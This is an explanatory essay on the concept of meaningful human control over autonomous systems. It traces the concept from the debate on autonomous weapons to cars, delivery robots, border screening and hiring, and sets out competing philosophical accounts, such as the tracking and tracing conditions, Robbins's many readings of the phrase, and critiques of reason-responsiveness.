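# Meaningful human control: what it means in different domains and how it can be measured

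## What is meaningful human control, and where did the idea come from?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep control over autonomous systems, and that this control be substantive enough to serve its purposes, such as ensuring that somebody can answer for what the system does. Autonomous systems carry out tasks without a person directing each step, such as a weapon that picks its own targets, a car that steers itself, or software that scores job applicants. Most people who use the phrase agree that humans should keep some control over such systems, but they disagree about what makes that control meaningful.

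The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. It entered that debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a UK organisation that campaigns on weapons and the law. The British government had promised parliament that weapons systems would always remain under human control. Its Ministry of Defence had meanwhile published a doctrine note that called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and suggested that this could be legal. Article 36 objected that the promise meant little until someone defined human control. Humans would set at least some parameters for any weapon that anyone envisages, so some minimal control would always exist. Article 36 wanted more than this minimum: the people planning an attack should have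 adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects; a person should start the attack by a positive action; and those who assessed the information and carried out the attack should be accountable for the outcome.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) reduced the case to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any real sense. If both are true, there is a threshold between no control and enough control, and "meaningful" is a name for that threshold. The organisation acknowledged that the word does not specify where the threshold lies. It replied to critics who found the word vague that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient"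 would be equally vague until states worked out what the control had to consist of.

The premise about the button also counts against the common practice of describing human involvement by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A human *in* the loop approves each action, a human *on* the loop supervises and can intervene, and a human *out of* the loop takes no part during operation. With delivery robots, for example, a remote operator might approve every road crossing, watch the video from a dozen robots and stop one when necessary, or leave the robots to themselves. These terms describe a person's position, but a person in any of these positions may contribute nothing useful. The person in Article 36's (2014) example is fully in the loop, but only presses the fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

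A person can be present without having meaningful control for reasons other than a lack of information. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally. Someone may also affect the outcome but lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or misjudge what the machine can do.

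### The responsibility gap

Some critics of autonomous weapons doubted that machines could draw the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as the one between combatants and civilians. Others thought it wrong in principle to let a machine make life-and-death decisions, however well it made them. Critics also argued that if such a weapon killed the wrong people, there might be no one who could justly be blamed. This last complaint is older than the campaign and is not specific to weapons.

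Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap* gave the problem its current name. Its argument starts from the principle that responsibility requires control. A manufacturer passes control of a device to the user by supplying a manual that specifies how the device will behave. Someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. Neither case covers a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

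Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's toy robot dog, that adjusts how it walks to improve its performance. It finds by experiment that galloping saves battery power, gallops round the apartment, and injures a small child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on. This is an example of a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but no one can properly be held responsible, because no one had enough control over what it did.

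Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having a person check every output. His example is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were there to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. Every later theory of meaningful human control faces the same difficulty of keeping someone responsible without taking away the independence that made the machine worth building.

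### From weapons to cars, surgery and hiring

Many governments that would not support a ban on autonomous weapons were comfortable with a demand for "meaningful human control". Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, attribute this to the phrase's practical advantages. It allows some autonomy in weapons, provided that people can control the result, and people without technical training can understand it. It also spared diplomats the intractable problem of defining "autonomy", although states have argued in UN talks ever since about what control requires. By 2015 the phrase had appeared in an open letter, signed by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and about a thousand researchers, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control.

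None of these attractions depends on weapons, and the phrase soon spread to other fields. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued in 2018 that transport accidents, health care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) cited existing work on automated cars, truck convoys, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation, and added a hiring system they had devised.

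The demand changes somewhat when it is applied outside weapons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted to set a limit on machines. With cars, more human control is not obviously better. Abbink and colleagues note that a self-driving car would eliminate drunk driving, and they warn against overrating human control. In the hiring example of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, software scores video interviews and lists the candidates who pass. The employer sets the passing score but isn't told how the software computes the scores. Without that explanation, an employer who approved every list would be in the loop but in not much better a position than the person at the fire button.

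### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of control that covered such different systems and that engineers could design for. They took its structure from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to go, because the mechanism does not respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing responds to reasons, but they are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

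The tracking condition requires the system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This requirement applies no matter how many layers of software and machinery separate the human from the effect.

The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a proper understanding on the part of at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them, such as blame, because of what it does. The term comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink.

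A delivery robot that gets in the way of an ambulance shows how the conditions work. Nicol (2026) reported such a case in *LAFD Ambulance, Delivery Robot Collide in Hollywood*. The two collided in January, and the patient had to continue in another ambulance. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has also documented larger driverless vehicles blocking ambulances and driving into active emergency scenes.

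Suppose a delivery robot stops on a crossing just as an ambulance needs to get through. The relevant human reason is to clear the way because a life may depend on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain what it takes for a system to track such a reason by adapting a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, a test of what would happen if circumstances were different. The robot would have to clear the road if an ambulance needed it, and carry on with its delivery if none did. Both conditions must hold across a wide range of situations, such as at night, in rain, or when the ambulance is half hidden behind a bus. A robot that turns off the crossing at the right moment only because its route goes that way does not pass. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves with the temperature but not when only the humidity changes.

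A system can also respond dependably to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow, since most of the wolf photographs had been taken in snow. In 1st Responder News, a firefighter described a delivery robot that came through a fire scene. The crew stopped work, then moved a ladder and a hose line so that it could get out. The robot's logistics manager said it would have recognised a traffic cone and kept clear. People care whether firefighters are at work, which cones often indicate, but nobody had put one out at this fire.

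Better sensors are one remedy. Another is to change the surroundings, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept as a legitimate way to improve tracking. They give the example of a separate lane for automated vehicles. Fire crews could routinely set out cones, or the company could keep its robots away from streets with an active emergency call.

Before anyone can test the robot, someone still has to make a moral judgement about whose reasons count. The restaurant wants its food to arrive hot and the city wants its ambulances to get through, but the tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put the traffic rules set by the public authority above any individual driver's interpretation of them, and on that approach the ambulance takes priority. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. They hold that if a commander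 knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon satisfies both conditions, because it responds to the commander's bad reasons and the commander is plainly culpable.

Now suppose the robot does not move and the patient dies. The engineers knew it could not detect ambulances, but they assumed the staff who monitor the fleet would handle emergencies, and never thought of such an outcome as their responsibility. The supervisor on duty accepted that emergencies were her job, but believed the robots pulled aside by themselves. No single person had both the technical knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it. They conclude that no one satisfies the tracing condition and that a responsibility gap opens, although nobody intended any misuse.

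A contract that made the supervisor liable would not close the gap, because on their account a person needs enough training and experience to understand what the system can do and to see its actions as their own. A supervisor with that preparation can also stop the robot before it blocks anyone, so they regard tracing as more than a way to find someone to blame. Some critics accept this part of the theory but doubt that a system must also respond to human reasons if somebody can answer for it.

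### From a concept to something designers can check

Both conditions remain abstract. No instrument can measure a supervisor's moral understanding, and "responds to the relevant reasons" is too vague to serve as an engineering specification on its own. To *operationalise* a concept is to turn it into things that people can design for, check or observe, in numbers or in words. For the robot's supervisor, the idea of being able to step in might become a limit on how late an alert may reach her screen, a set of interview questions about what she thinks the robot can detect, or a count of how often she stopped a robot that was blocking the road.

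The interview answers and the count are *proxies*, things that researchers can observe and measure in place of control itself. A proxy can be misleading. A supervisor who hit the stop button at every alert, without looking, would get a perfect score on the count of blocked roads, but she would be pressing a button without understanding the situation, which Article 36 does not consider meaningful control.

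The demand for human control now appears in official texts. In 2019 the states that belong to the UN convention on conventional weapons endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wrote in 2021 that engineers still lacked clear requirements, and they raised questions about tracking and tracing that a robot company would soon face. They asked which human is the relevant one, how a machine is to recognise a moral reason, and whether the system itself has to detect if its supervisor understands it or a rule about who may supervise it is enough. A company can show a regulator its stop button, training records and logs, but it has no agreed way to show that these amount to meaningful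 control.

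## How many different things can the phrase mean?

"Meaningful human control" of the delivery robot that blocked an ambulance could mean control by the engineers who built it, the supervisor who watched over it, the city that allowed it onto the street, or the ambulance crew who had to get past it. Scott Robbins, a philosopher at the University of Bonn, set out the possibilities in *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2024, first online in July 2023) by asking what each word in the phrase could refer to.

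"Meaningful" can describe the human. Control then has to lie with somebody who is fit to exercise it, and who is fit depends on the system. Robbins says that he, though a capable adult, has none of the knowledge needed to control software that looks for disease in X-rays. Tesla tells Autopilot users to watch the road and be ready to brake, which rules out children, people with poor sight and people who are drunk. When Uber was developing self-driving cars, its test drivers needed a clean driving record and had to pass driving tests and an interview before three weeks of training. Robbins accepts that such requirements may no longer apply once a car never needs its passenger to take over.

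More often, authors use "meaningful" to describe the control. A person's control may be worth little because human attention is limited. Robbins cites research in which drivers needed 8 to 15 seconds on average to grasp the traffic situation after a warning, which is far too long in an emergency. A person may also have plenty of time but not know enough. If software labels a traveller "high-risk" because of a pattern that no human would have spotted, an expert could study the label for a week and still not know whether to endorse it.

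"Meaningful" can also be read as a noun, so that the phrase means human control over *the meaningful*, or what counts as good, beautiful or worth doing. Robbins distinguishes applying a standard from setting one. A bank's software might apply the bank's lending rules more evenly than a tired loan officer would. But if the software derives its own rules from past loans and nobody can read them, then no one at the bank has decided what makes a person worth lending to. Robbins has the same worry about Warner Brothers' deal with Cinelytic, which sells AI for choosing which films to finance.

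"Human" may describe a style of control, which even a machine could exercise. Chess commentators use "engine move" in a similar way, for a move that a computer would find and a person would not. Robbins puts the tracking condition under this meaning, because a system might respond to human moral reasons with no person involved in a particular decision. He doubts that such control by machines is possible or desirable.

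Otherwise, "human" refers to whoever should be in control, and Robbins considers four candidates, including designers, operators and governments. Designers, unlike operators, can decline to build something. Google employees used this power when they protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Operators need enough information to recognise a mistake and a way to correct it. Governments can set legal limits, as the European Union does in its AI Act, or give their control away, as Robbins says happened when Boeing was left to certify its own 737 Max aircraft.

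The remaining candidate is the *subject*, someone who is affected by a system but does not operate it. Robbins is a subject when he cycles through town. He makes eye contact with drivers to check that they have seen him, and changes course if he can't. Eye contact with a passenger in an automated car doesn't show him whether the car has detected him. He doesn't control the car in either case, but with the automated car he loses the information that let him control his own safety.

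The last word, "control", raises the question of what people are to control. The table gives one example for each of Robbins's readings.

| Word | What it may refer to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | A suitable human | Only someone with medical training can check software that reads X-rays |
| Meaningful | Control that is effective | A driver who needs 8 to 15 seconds to understand the situation cannot take over in time |
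| Meaningful | The things that matter in life | A studio lets software influence which films deserve funding |
| Human | A human-like style | A chess program plays a move that a person might have chosen |
| Human | The designer | Google staff object to building AI for the military |
| Human | The operator | A border official can check and overturn a "high-risk" label |
| Human | The subject | A cyclist cannot catch a driver's eye because the car drives itself |
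| Human | The government | A law forbids certain uses of AI |
| Control | Over training data | Of 2,436 training images with known skin colour, a skin cancer system had 10 of darker skin |
| Control | Over inputs | An employer keeps applicants' social media feeds out of a hiring system |
| Control | Over outputs | A system may identify objects in a picture but may not rate people as dangerous |
| Control | Over where AI is allowed | Society restricts AI much as it keeps chainsaws out of daycare centres |
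| Control | Over the good life | Pupils force smiles so that classroom software will count them as engaged |

Three readings of "meaningful", five of "human" and five of "control" would give 75 versions of the phrase if every combination were possible. Many of these overlap or make little sense. For instance, a government that bans AI from some setting is already exercising control over where AI is allowed. But even a fraction of 75 is a lot of meanings for one phrase, and people tend to use it as if its meaning were obvious.

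### Enveloping

*Enveloping* combines several of these forms of control. It means restricting a system's inputs, outputs and setting so that people know in advance what it can encounter and do. Industrial robots usually work this way, in factories that keep people out of reach and limit what the robots have to deal with. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described how cars could be enveloped too. Sensors in the road would give the car the positions of lanes and junctions, and barriers would keep pedestrians out. A muddy stop sign could not cause an accident, because the car would not rely on detecting it. Floridi noted that the expense might not be worthwhile.

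Robbins had argued before his 2024 paper that enveloping gives people more control than attempts to explain a system's reasoning. A doctor may never learn why the skin cancer software classified a mole as harmless. But if she knows that its training images included almost no dark skin, she can give the result less weight for a patient with dark skin, or ignore it. A delivery company that kept its robots away from streets with an active emergency call would also be enveloping them.

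Wood (2026), a philosopher who writes on military technology, defends a similar view about weapons. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm or construction machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or send it out only at night, when they expect enemy tanks but no farmers. Wood counts such limits as meaningful control even if nobody can guide or recall the weapon after launch.

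This kind of control is only as good as the knowledge behind it, and a farmer who harvests at night would be in danger. Enveloping also helps less when the output is a judgement about a person. An employer can withhold social media feeds from a hiring system so that it cannot detect a woman's plans to have children, which employers may not ask about, but the score may be just as hard to check as before. Restricting a setting can also move control from one group to another. On Floridi's roads, designers would gain control over what the car encounters by excluding cyclists like Robbins.

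### The combination used for weapons

Robbins contends that the debate on autonomous weapons has read the phrase in only one way, with *meaningful* describing the control, *human* referring to the operator, and *control* referring to control over the weapon's outputs. Some definitions fit this reading. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, draws on earlier reviews to define the concept as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions". Wood cites Robbins and grants that each word can be analyzed separately, but replies that the debate still has a shared subject, the relation between humans and what machines do, and is not about which humans are involved.

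Robbins's claim does not describe everyone who writes about weapons. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* imagines a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants. Public discussion turns to whether the operator had meaningful control. The article calls this the wrong question and focuses instead on the designers, the developers and the planner who authorised the weapon's use in that area. The need for this argument suggests that Robbins is right about the usual habit.

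"Over outputs" is the weaker part of Robbins's claim. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, two early proponents of the concept, urged states to consider factors that include predictable and reliable technology, transparent systems, accurate information for users, the chance to intervene in time and mechanisms for accountability. An operator in the field cannot make a weapon predictable, so part of this work falls to designers. Robbins himself quotes a demand by Article 36 that users control where and for how long a weapon is used. These limits apply before there is any output to approve or reject.

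### The case of Eyal Weizman

In February 2020 Eyal Weizman was about to fly to Miami for an exhibition by Forensic Architecture, the London research agency he founded to investigate human rights violations. Two days before the flight, the US embassy emailed him that it had revoked his visa waiver. Weizman recalls in *The algorithm is watching you* that the notice gave no reason and no opportunity to appeal. When he went to the embassy to apply for a visa, an officer told him that "the algorithm" had identified a security threat.

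The officer did not know what had triggered the alert. He suggested it might be something Weizman was involved in, people he had met, places he had visited, hotels he had stayed in, or a pattern among these. He asked for 15 years of travel history, including who had paid for the trips. He said investigators could assess the case faster if Weizman named anyone in his network who might have set off the alert. Weizman declined. His work depends on activists and other vulnerable people who trust him with sensitive information.

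Robbins attributes the alert to software from a company called DataRobot. The Intercept's *Homeland Security Algorithm Revokes U.S. Visa of War Crimes Investigator Eyal Weizman* (2020) reports that the Department of Homeland Security paid DataRobot $200,000 in 2018 to test models for identifying high-risk passengers, but does not say that one of those models flagged Weizman. The public record does not show which software flagged him or how much the department's own staff could see. An outsider can still compare how different readings of the phrase apply to the case.

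If "meaningful" describes the human, the arrangement may well have been satisfactory, since an embassy official handled the application and government investigators were available to look into it. But it was not satisfactory if the word describes the control, because the official had no basis for confirming or rejecting the label, however qualified he was. According to The Intercept, he said he could not see what the system had flagged and asked Weizman to help him figure it out.

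Control over inputs looks doubtful as well. Weizman suspected that the software searched for associations between people, places and communications. His team had investigated a 2018 chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma by reading about the effects of chlorine, following YouTube channels run by people close to the resistance, and messaging people in Syria. Such software might not distinguish this research from a dangerous person's activity. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, another group that investigates using public sources, suggested that online activists might have sent the US authorities false complaints about Weizman. If he was right, people who wanted to harm Weizman had some control over the system's inputs.

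Robbins points out that nobody can verify a "high-risk" label after acting on it. When officials turn a traveller away, they never learn whether he would have done anything wrong, so better access would not help them detect the system's mistakes.

Weizman, the subject, had almost no control. He didn't know what he had done to cause the alert, so he couldn't avoid doing it again, and the only option the officer gave him was to expose other people. His position resembles the cyclist's, except that the cyclist can get off the road.

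The US government may have had all the control it wanted. Margaret Huang, then head of Amnesty International USA, called the decision "ideological exclusion via algorithm". If she was right, the system carried out government policy despite the officer's ignorance. If the alert was an error, the government had lost control of this border decision, although Weizman's experience at the embassy would have been the same.

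Fixing one of these failures would leave others in place. If the officer had received a full explanation and been able to clear the alert himself, Weizman would still have had no reasons and no appeal. If the law had instead entitled Weizman to reasons and an appeal before an independent judge, he would have had some control, but the officer would have understood no more than before.

### One concept or several?

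Robbins treats the readings as compatible. He concludes that designers, operators, bystanders and governments all need suitable forms of control, that this control has to be meaningful, and that it has to go to people who are fit for it. Only the human-like control reading really conflicts with most of the others, because they require a person to be in control of the decision, while it requires only a machine that decides in a human way.

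Most of the remaining readings fit the philosopher Daniel Dennett's general definition of control. The Centre for Military Ethics' *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* begins with this definition, under which A controls B if A can bring B into whichever of its normal states A wants. A could be a designer, an operator or a government, and B could be training data, inputs, outputs or permitted settings. Requirements about skill, knowledge and time specify what A needs to be able to do this. On this view, a weapons expert and a hospital manager who disagree about meaningful human control may share a concept of control but differ about what A and B are, or what A needs.

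Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is relative to who has it and at what level. One group may control a situation in which another has lost control, which would describe Weizman and the US government if the alert was deliberate policy.

But a shared concept does not guarantee a shared goal. The names the officer wanted might have helped the investigators understand the case, but handing them over would have reduced whatever control Weizman's contacts had over who knew about them. So more control under each reading is not always better, and someone has to decide whose control matters more.

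This is also where Wood's reply falls short. In his own example, he can leave aside *which* humans are involved with little harm, because the people who set the limits on an anti-tank weapon are also the people who should answer for its use. In Weizman's case, the question of who had control can't be left aside, because he would still have had a complaint even if the relation between the officials and their software had been perfect.

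Several authors cite Robbins for the claim that the phrase has no agreed meaning, and then work with one meaning. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, cites him for the claim that the concept is vague and contested in law, then uses tracking and tracing as a "domain neutral" framework. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe his analysis of the three words, but then call meaningful human control "a unified concept" in which "meaningful" modifies "control". That is the most common reading in his list, and they give no argument against the others.

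Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, more explicitly label their version "MHC as reason-responsiveness" to distinguish it from other approaches, citing Robbins among others. They also argue that patients, as well as clinicians, need control, because patients contribute knowledge of their own symptoms and take part in decisions about treatment. One of the paper's cases is software that helps clinicians manage pain. If the software and the routines around it leave no room for what patients know, clinicians may have control while patients lose theirs. In Robbins's terms, this extends the tracking approach to the subject.

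Diplomats' use of the phrase does not fit any of his readings well. In a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and Moyes wrote that "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs collective definition, and they often left the word out. They described the whole phrase as a space for discussion and negotiation. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly treat it as a placeholder whose content even its supporters have not settled. On this view, states that mean different things by the phrase are not making a mistake, because the negotiations exist to resolve the difference.

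Not everyone accepts this. After a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, a commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law complained that the concept had been "fundamentally misunderstood and misrepresented" in ten years of debate, which implies that it already has some content. A placeholder may keep governments talking, but engineers cannot design a system to meet it and researchers cannot measure it.

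### Is the good life too broad to test?

The broadest of Robbins's readings is control over what counts as a good human life and how to achieve one. He worries that people will adapt themselves to machines. Besides the pupils with their forced smiles, he imagines writers who simplify their prose for the software that evaluates it, and people who keep their political beliefs to themselves for fear of losing a visa. He also applies this reading to the climate, because dependence on AI that uses a lot of energy could limit how future generations live.

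Dennett's definition fits these examples poorly because it starts from what A wants, and Robbins fears that AI will change what people want. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so being in control includes deciding what to aim for. They also distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable food supply. They observe that other writers often imply, without making clear how, that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of everything else.

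Either loss can happen without the other. In Robbins's classroom, the pupils would still be practising their smiles even if the teacher could correct every engagement score. The good life therefore looks like a separate concept rather than another blank to fill in. A person could have every form of control an operator might want over a system without learning from it whether the system was changing people's aims.

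It is also much harder to test. An experimenter can present a robot's supervisor with fifty blocked ambulances and count how many she clears, but no such trial could show whether a society still decides for itself what a good life is. People have always adapted to those who judge them, and pupils made a show of attention for teachers long before software scored them. Robbins considers a similar objection about calculators and spell checkers. He answers that a machine that *evaluates* writing is new, and that its standard may differ from the human one, especially for original writing. Researchers could check this by asking people to write for a machine grader or a human one and having readers compare the results. However, the findings would be about school essays and would not settle much about the good life.

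Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, cites Robbins for the point that the phrase has many interpretations, then applies it to the narrower case of people who make art with generative AI. Here the purpose of control is to keep the work the creator's own, rather than to ensure safety or accountability. If a user asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system has followed the instruction, but its default style may have determined most of the picture's look. If the platform then keeps offering whatever the user accepted before, old preferences can crowd out new ones.

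Cao therefore sets four conditions. The creator's reasons must be able to develop during the work, and the creator must be able to reflect on those changes. The changes must affect how the work turns out, and the creator must be able to reject the system's direction and take another. Cao turns these conditions into questions for creators to ask themselves, adapted from questions that investors ask company founders. For example, creators ask what the AI produced that changed their view and why, and what they would reject even if it were visually impressive.

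The answers would be self-reports, and someone whose taste a platform had shaped might answer with complete confidence. But they would concern a particular picture or song, and another person could compare them with the drafts. Answers about the good life in general could not be checked against anything so specific. If the good life were a condition that every system had to meet, the term would be too broad to test, because no designer could show whether a system met it. It works better as a consideration for a school or government deciding whether to use AI for some purpose at all.

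### What the list is for

Robbins says he wants to make people aware of the many ways in which humans can be out of control of AI, not to find the true meaning of the phrase. His reason is that designers and companies too often concentrate on one meaning and neglect the rest. A company that has given its operators a stop button might therefore use his list as a set of questions and discover that nobody has checked the training data, or that pedestrians cannot tell whether its vehicle has noticed them.

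Robbins doesn't rank the readings or set any thresholds. For this purpose, that matters more than their overlap or the fact that one or two of them belong to a different concept. He leaves to future work a framework for deciding which meanings apply to which systems. He also wants others to translate his readings into properties that designers can act on, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did for tracking and tracing.

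Without such a framework, an organisation can choose whichever reading it already satisfies. Homeland Security could have claimed that a human was in control because an official dealt with Weizman's application. If the department had been required to state who needs control, over what and for what purpose, Weizman could at least have objected that its answer left him out.

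## Must a system respond to human reasons, or is it enough that someone can answer for it?

Tracking concerns how a system behaves and tracing concerns the people behind it, so a system can satisfy one condition without the other. A manufacturer might know exactly which hazards its cars miss, sell them anyway and accept the blame for every crash. Those cars satisfy tracing because someone can answer for them, but they fail tracking because they don't respond to the reasons that matter. Another car might drive flawlessly without anyone at the company understanding how, and so satisfy tracking but not tracing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both conditions. Later authors have disputed whether tracking helps show who is responsible, and what researchers should measure depends on the answer.

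### A scale from values to intentions

The original theory did not specify which reasons a system should respond to when people want different things. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, proposed a way to order these reasons. They began with John Michon's model from traffic psychology, which divides driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic, and operating the wheel and pedals. As they read it, a car is under someone's control if it responds to that person at any of these levels. They considered this too weak a requirement, because someone who only chose the destination would meet it.

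They therefore drew on philosophers of action, who have long held that one movement can have many explanations. A car turns right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, but also because she is going home, and because she wants an early night so that she can do her job well. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a *proximity scale*, by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Intentions are closest, followed by plans, then norms, then values. The more distant reasons are usually more complex, and affect behaviour only through closer ones. Only the order matters, so someone's decision on Earth to steer a Mars rover round a crater is still the closest reason for its turn, even though the rover responds some 14 minutes later.

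Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car is late for a train and tells the car to go at 70 km/h where the limit is 50.

| Level | Who typically holds the reason | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Society | Nobody should die so that someone else can save five minutes |
| Norms | The traffic authority | The limit here is 50 km/h |
| Plans | The passenger | Catch the 6:10 train |
| Intentions | The passenger | Go at 70 km/h now |

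Mecacci and Santoni de Sio give two rules that a designer could build into such a car. The car should respond to a closer reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distant one. Among the reasons that remain, it should respond to the closest. The passenger's intention to go at 70 conflicts with the speed limit, so the car stays at 50. It keeps heading for the station because her plan to catch the train does not conflict with the limit. It also changes lanes if she asks it to and the lane is clear.

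The more distant reason may belong to the same person or to somebody else. In one example, Lucy is driving by hand in fog when her car swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen. The car overrides her intention to drive straight on in order to serve her own plan to get home safely. In another, John sees the wreck and would rather not stop, but his car pulls over, disconnects the steering wheel and tells him to put on his safety vest and help, because the duty to rescue is a more distant reason than his plan to go home.

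A car can respond to human reasons without understanding duties or values. A speed limiter, for example, holds the car at 50 without understanding why the limit exists. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count people, roads and laws as parts of the system, and designers can build the right response into any of them.

The scale also explains how a car can follow its driver's commands without being under meaningful human control. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. The car responded well to close reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it failed to detect the lorry and had no way to recognise that he was not going to intervene and then stop by itself. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control, provided it makes the system respond better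 to the right reasons.

However, the reasons closest to behaviour are not necessarily the most important. If the passenger is bleeding to death, saving her life is a value, and a literal reading of the two rules would set aside the speed limit that conflicts with it. But the safety of pedestrians is also a value, and the rules do not rank values. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the rules as one possible policy, which favours safety over individual freedom. They treat the choice of reasons as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree.

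They also use the scale to work out who is in control, by asking whose reasons the system responds to. In the example, the traffic authority controls the car's top speed and the passenger controls where it goes. In a 2018 paper on truck convoys, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues concluded that drivers are fully responsible for what a vehicle does to the extent that it fully responds to their intentions. Critics reject this step from tracking to responsibility.

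### Veluwenkamp's objection

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, starts by objecting that intentions, plans, norms and values are not reasons. Philosophers use "reason" in two senses. A *motivating* reason is the reason for which somebody acts, and on a standard account it is a mental state that combines a belief with a desire. A *normative* reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an action, and on the dominant view it is a fact.

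Motivating and normative reasons can differ because people make mistakes. The passenger wants to catch the 6:10 and believes that she will miss it at this speed, which gives her a motivating reason to go faster. If the train is running half an hour late, her belief is false and she has no such normative reason. She might also have the facts right but misjudge what they justify, for instance by taking a slow cyclist as a reason to pass with an inch to spare. People can make such mistakes at every level of the scale, whether about a turn of the wheel or a whole career. Veluwenkamp says that the scale currently covers motivating reasons or something close to them. He would keep the scale but have it cover normative reasons instead.

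His argument for the change starts from the theory of responsibility that tracking is based on. That theory has to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control. The addict acts on motivating reasons, since she craves a high and believes that the drug will supply it, but she cannot act on normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of stopping. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would have it. So the theory must be about normative reasons, and the tracking condition must be too, because its credibility depends on the theory.

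A defender of the original scale could argue that an ordinary car responds only to its driver's intentions, good or bad, and nobody thinks it creates a responsibility gap. But the driver can see that children are about to cross and brake for them, so driver and car together respond to normative reasons. Once the car does the driving, the human may contribute very little, and if the car only carries out intentions, nobody is there to correct them.

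The second part of the objection concerns blame. Veluwenkamp sets it out as an argument with three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

A reason is *agent-neutral* if it applies to everyone and *agent-relative* if it depends on who the person is. If someone should visit a woman because she is his mother, the reason is relative to him. If he should visit because it would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone who could produce as much has an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarianism recognises only agent-neutral reasons.

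Veluwenkamp supports the first premise with an imaginary weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Even if someone defined that as meaningful human control, the definition would not help identify who was responsible when the weapon killed someone unjustly. For the second premise, he quotes the theory's own proponents, including the claim about drivers and their intentions.

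The third premise is easiest to see in a driving example. Children waiting at the kerb outside a school are a reason for the car to slow down. On a utilitarian view, the passenger, the manufacturer and the traffic authority all share this reason equally, so a car that slows down is not tracking any one person's reasons. If the car fails to slow down and hits a child, it has missed a reason that belonged to all of them, and the failure does not single out any of them.

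The theory, as its proponents first defended it, is therefore incompatible with any view on which all reasons are agent-neutral. This does not show that tracking can never identify a responsible person, and someone who believes in special duties to one's own children or patients can avoid the conflict. But many versions of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, accept only agent-neutral reasons, and many opponents of consequentialism accept a large number of them. An engineer who used tracking to assign blame would be taking a side in moral philosophy, probably without knowing it.

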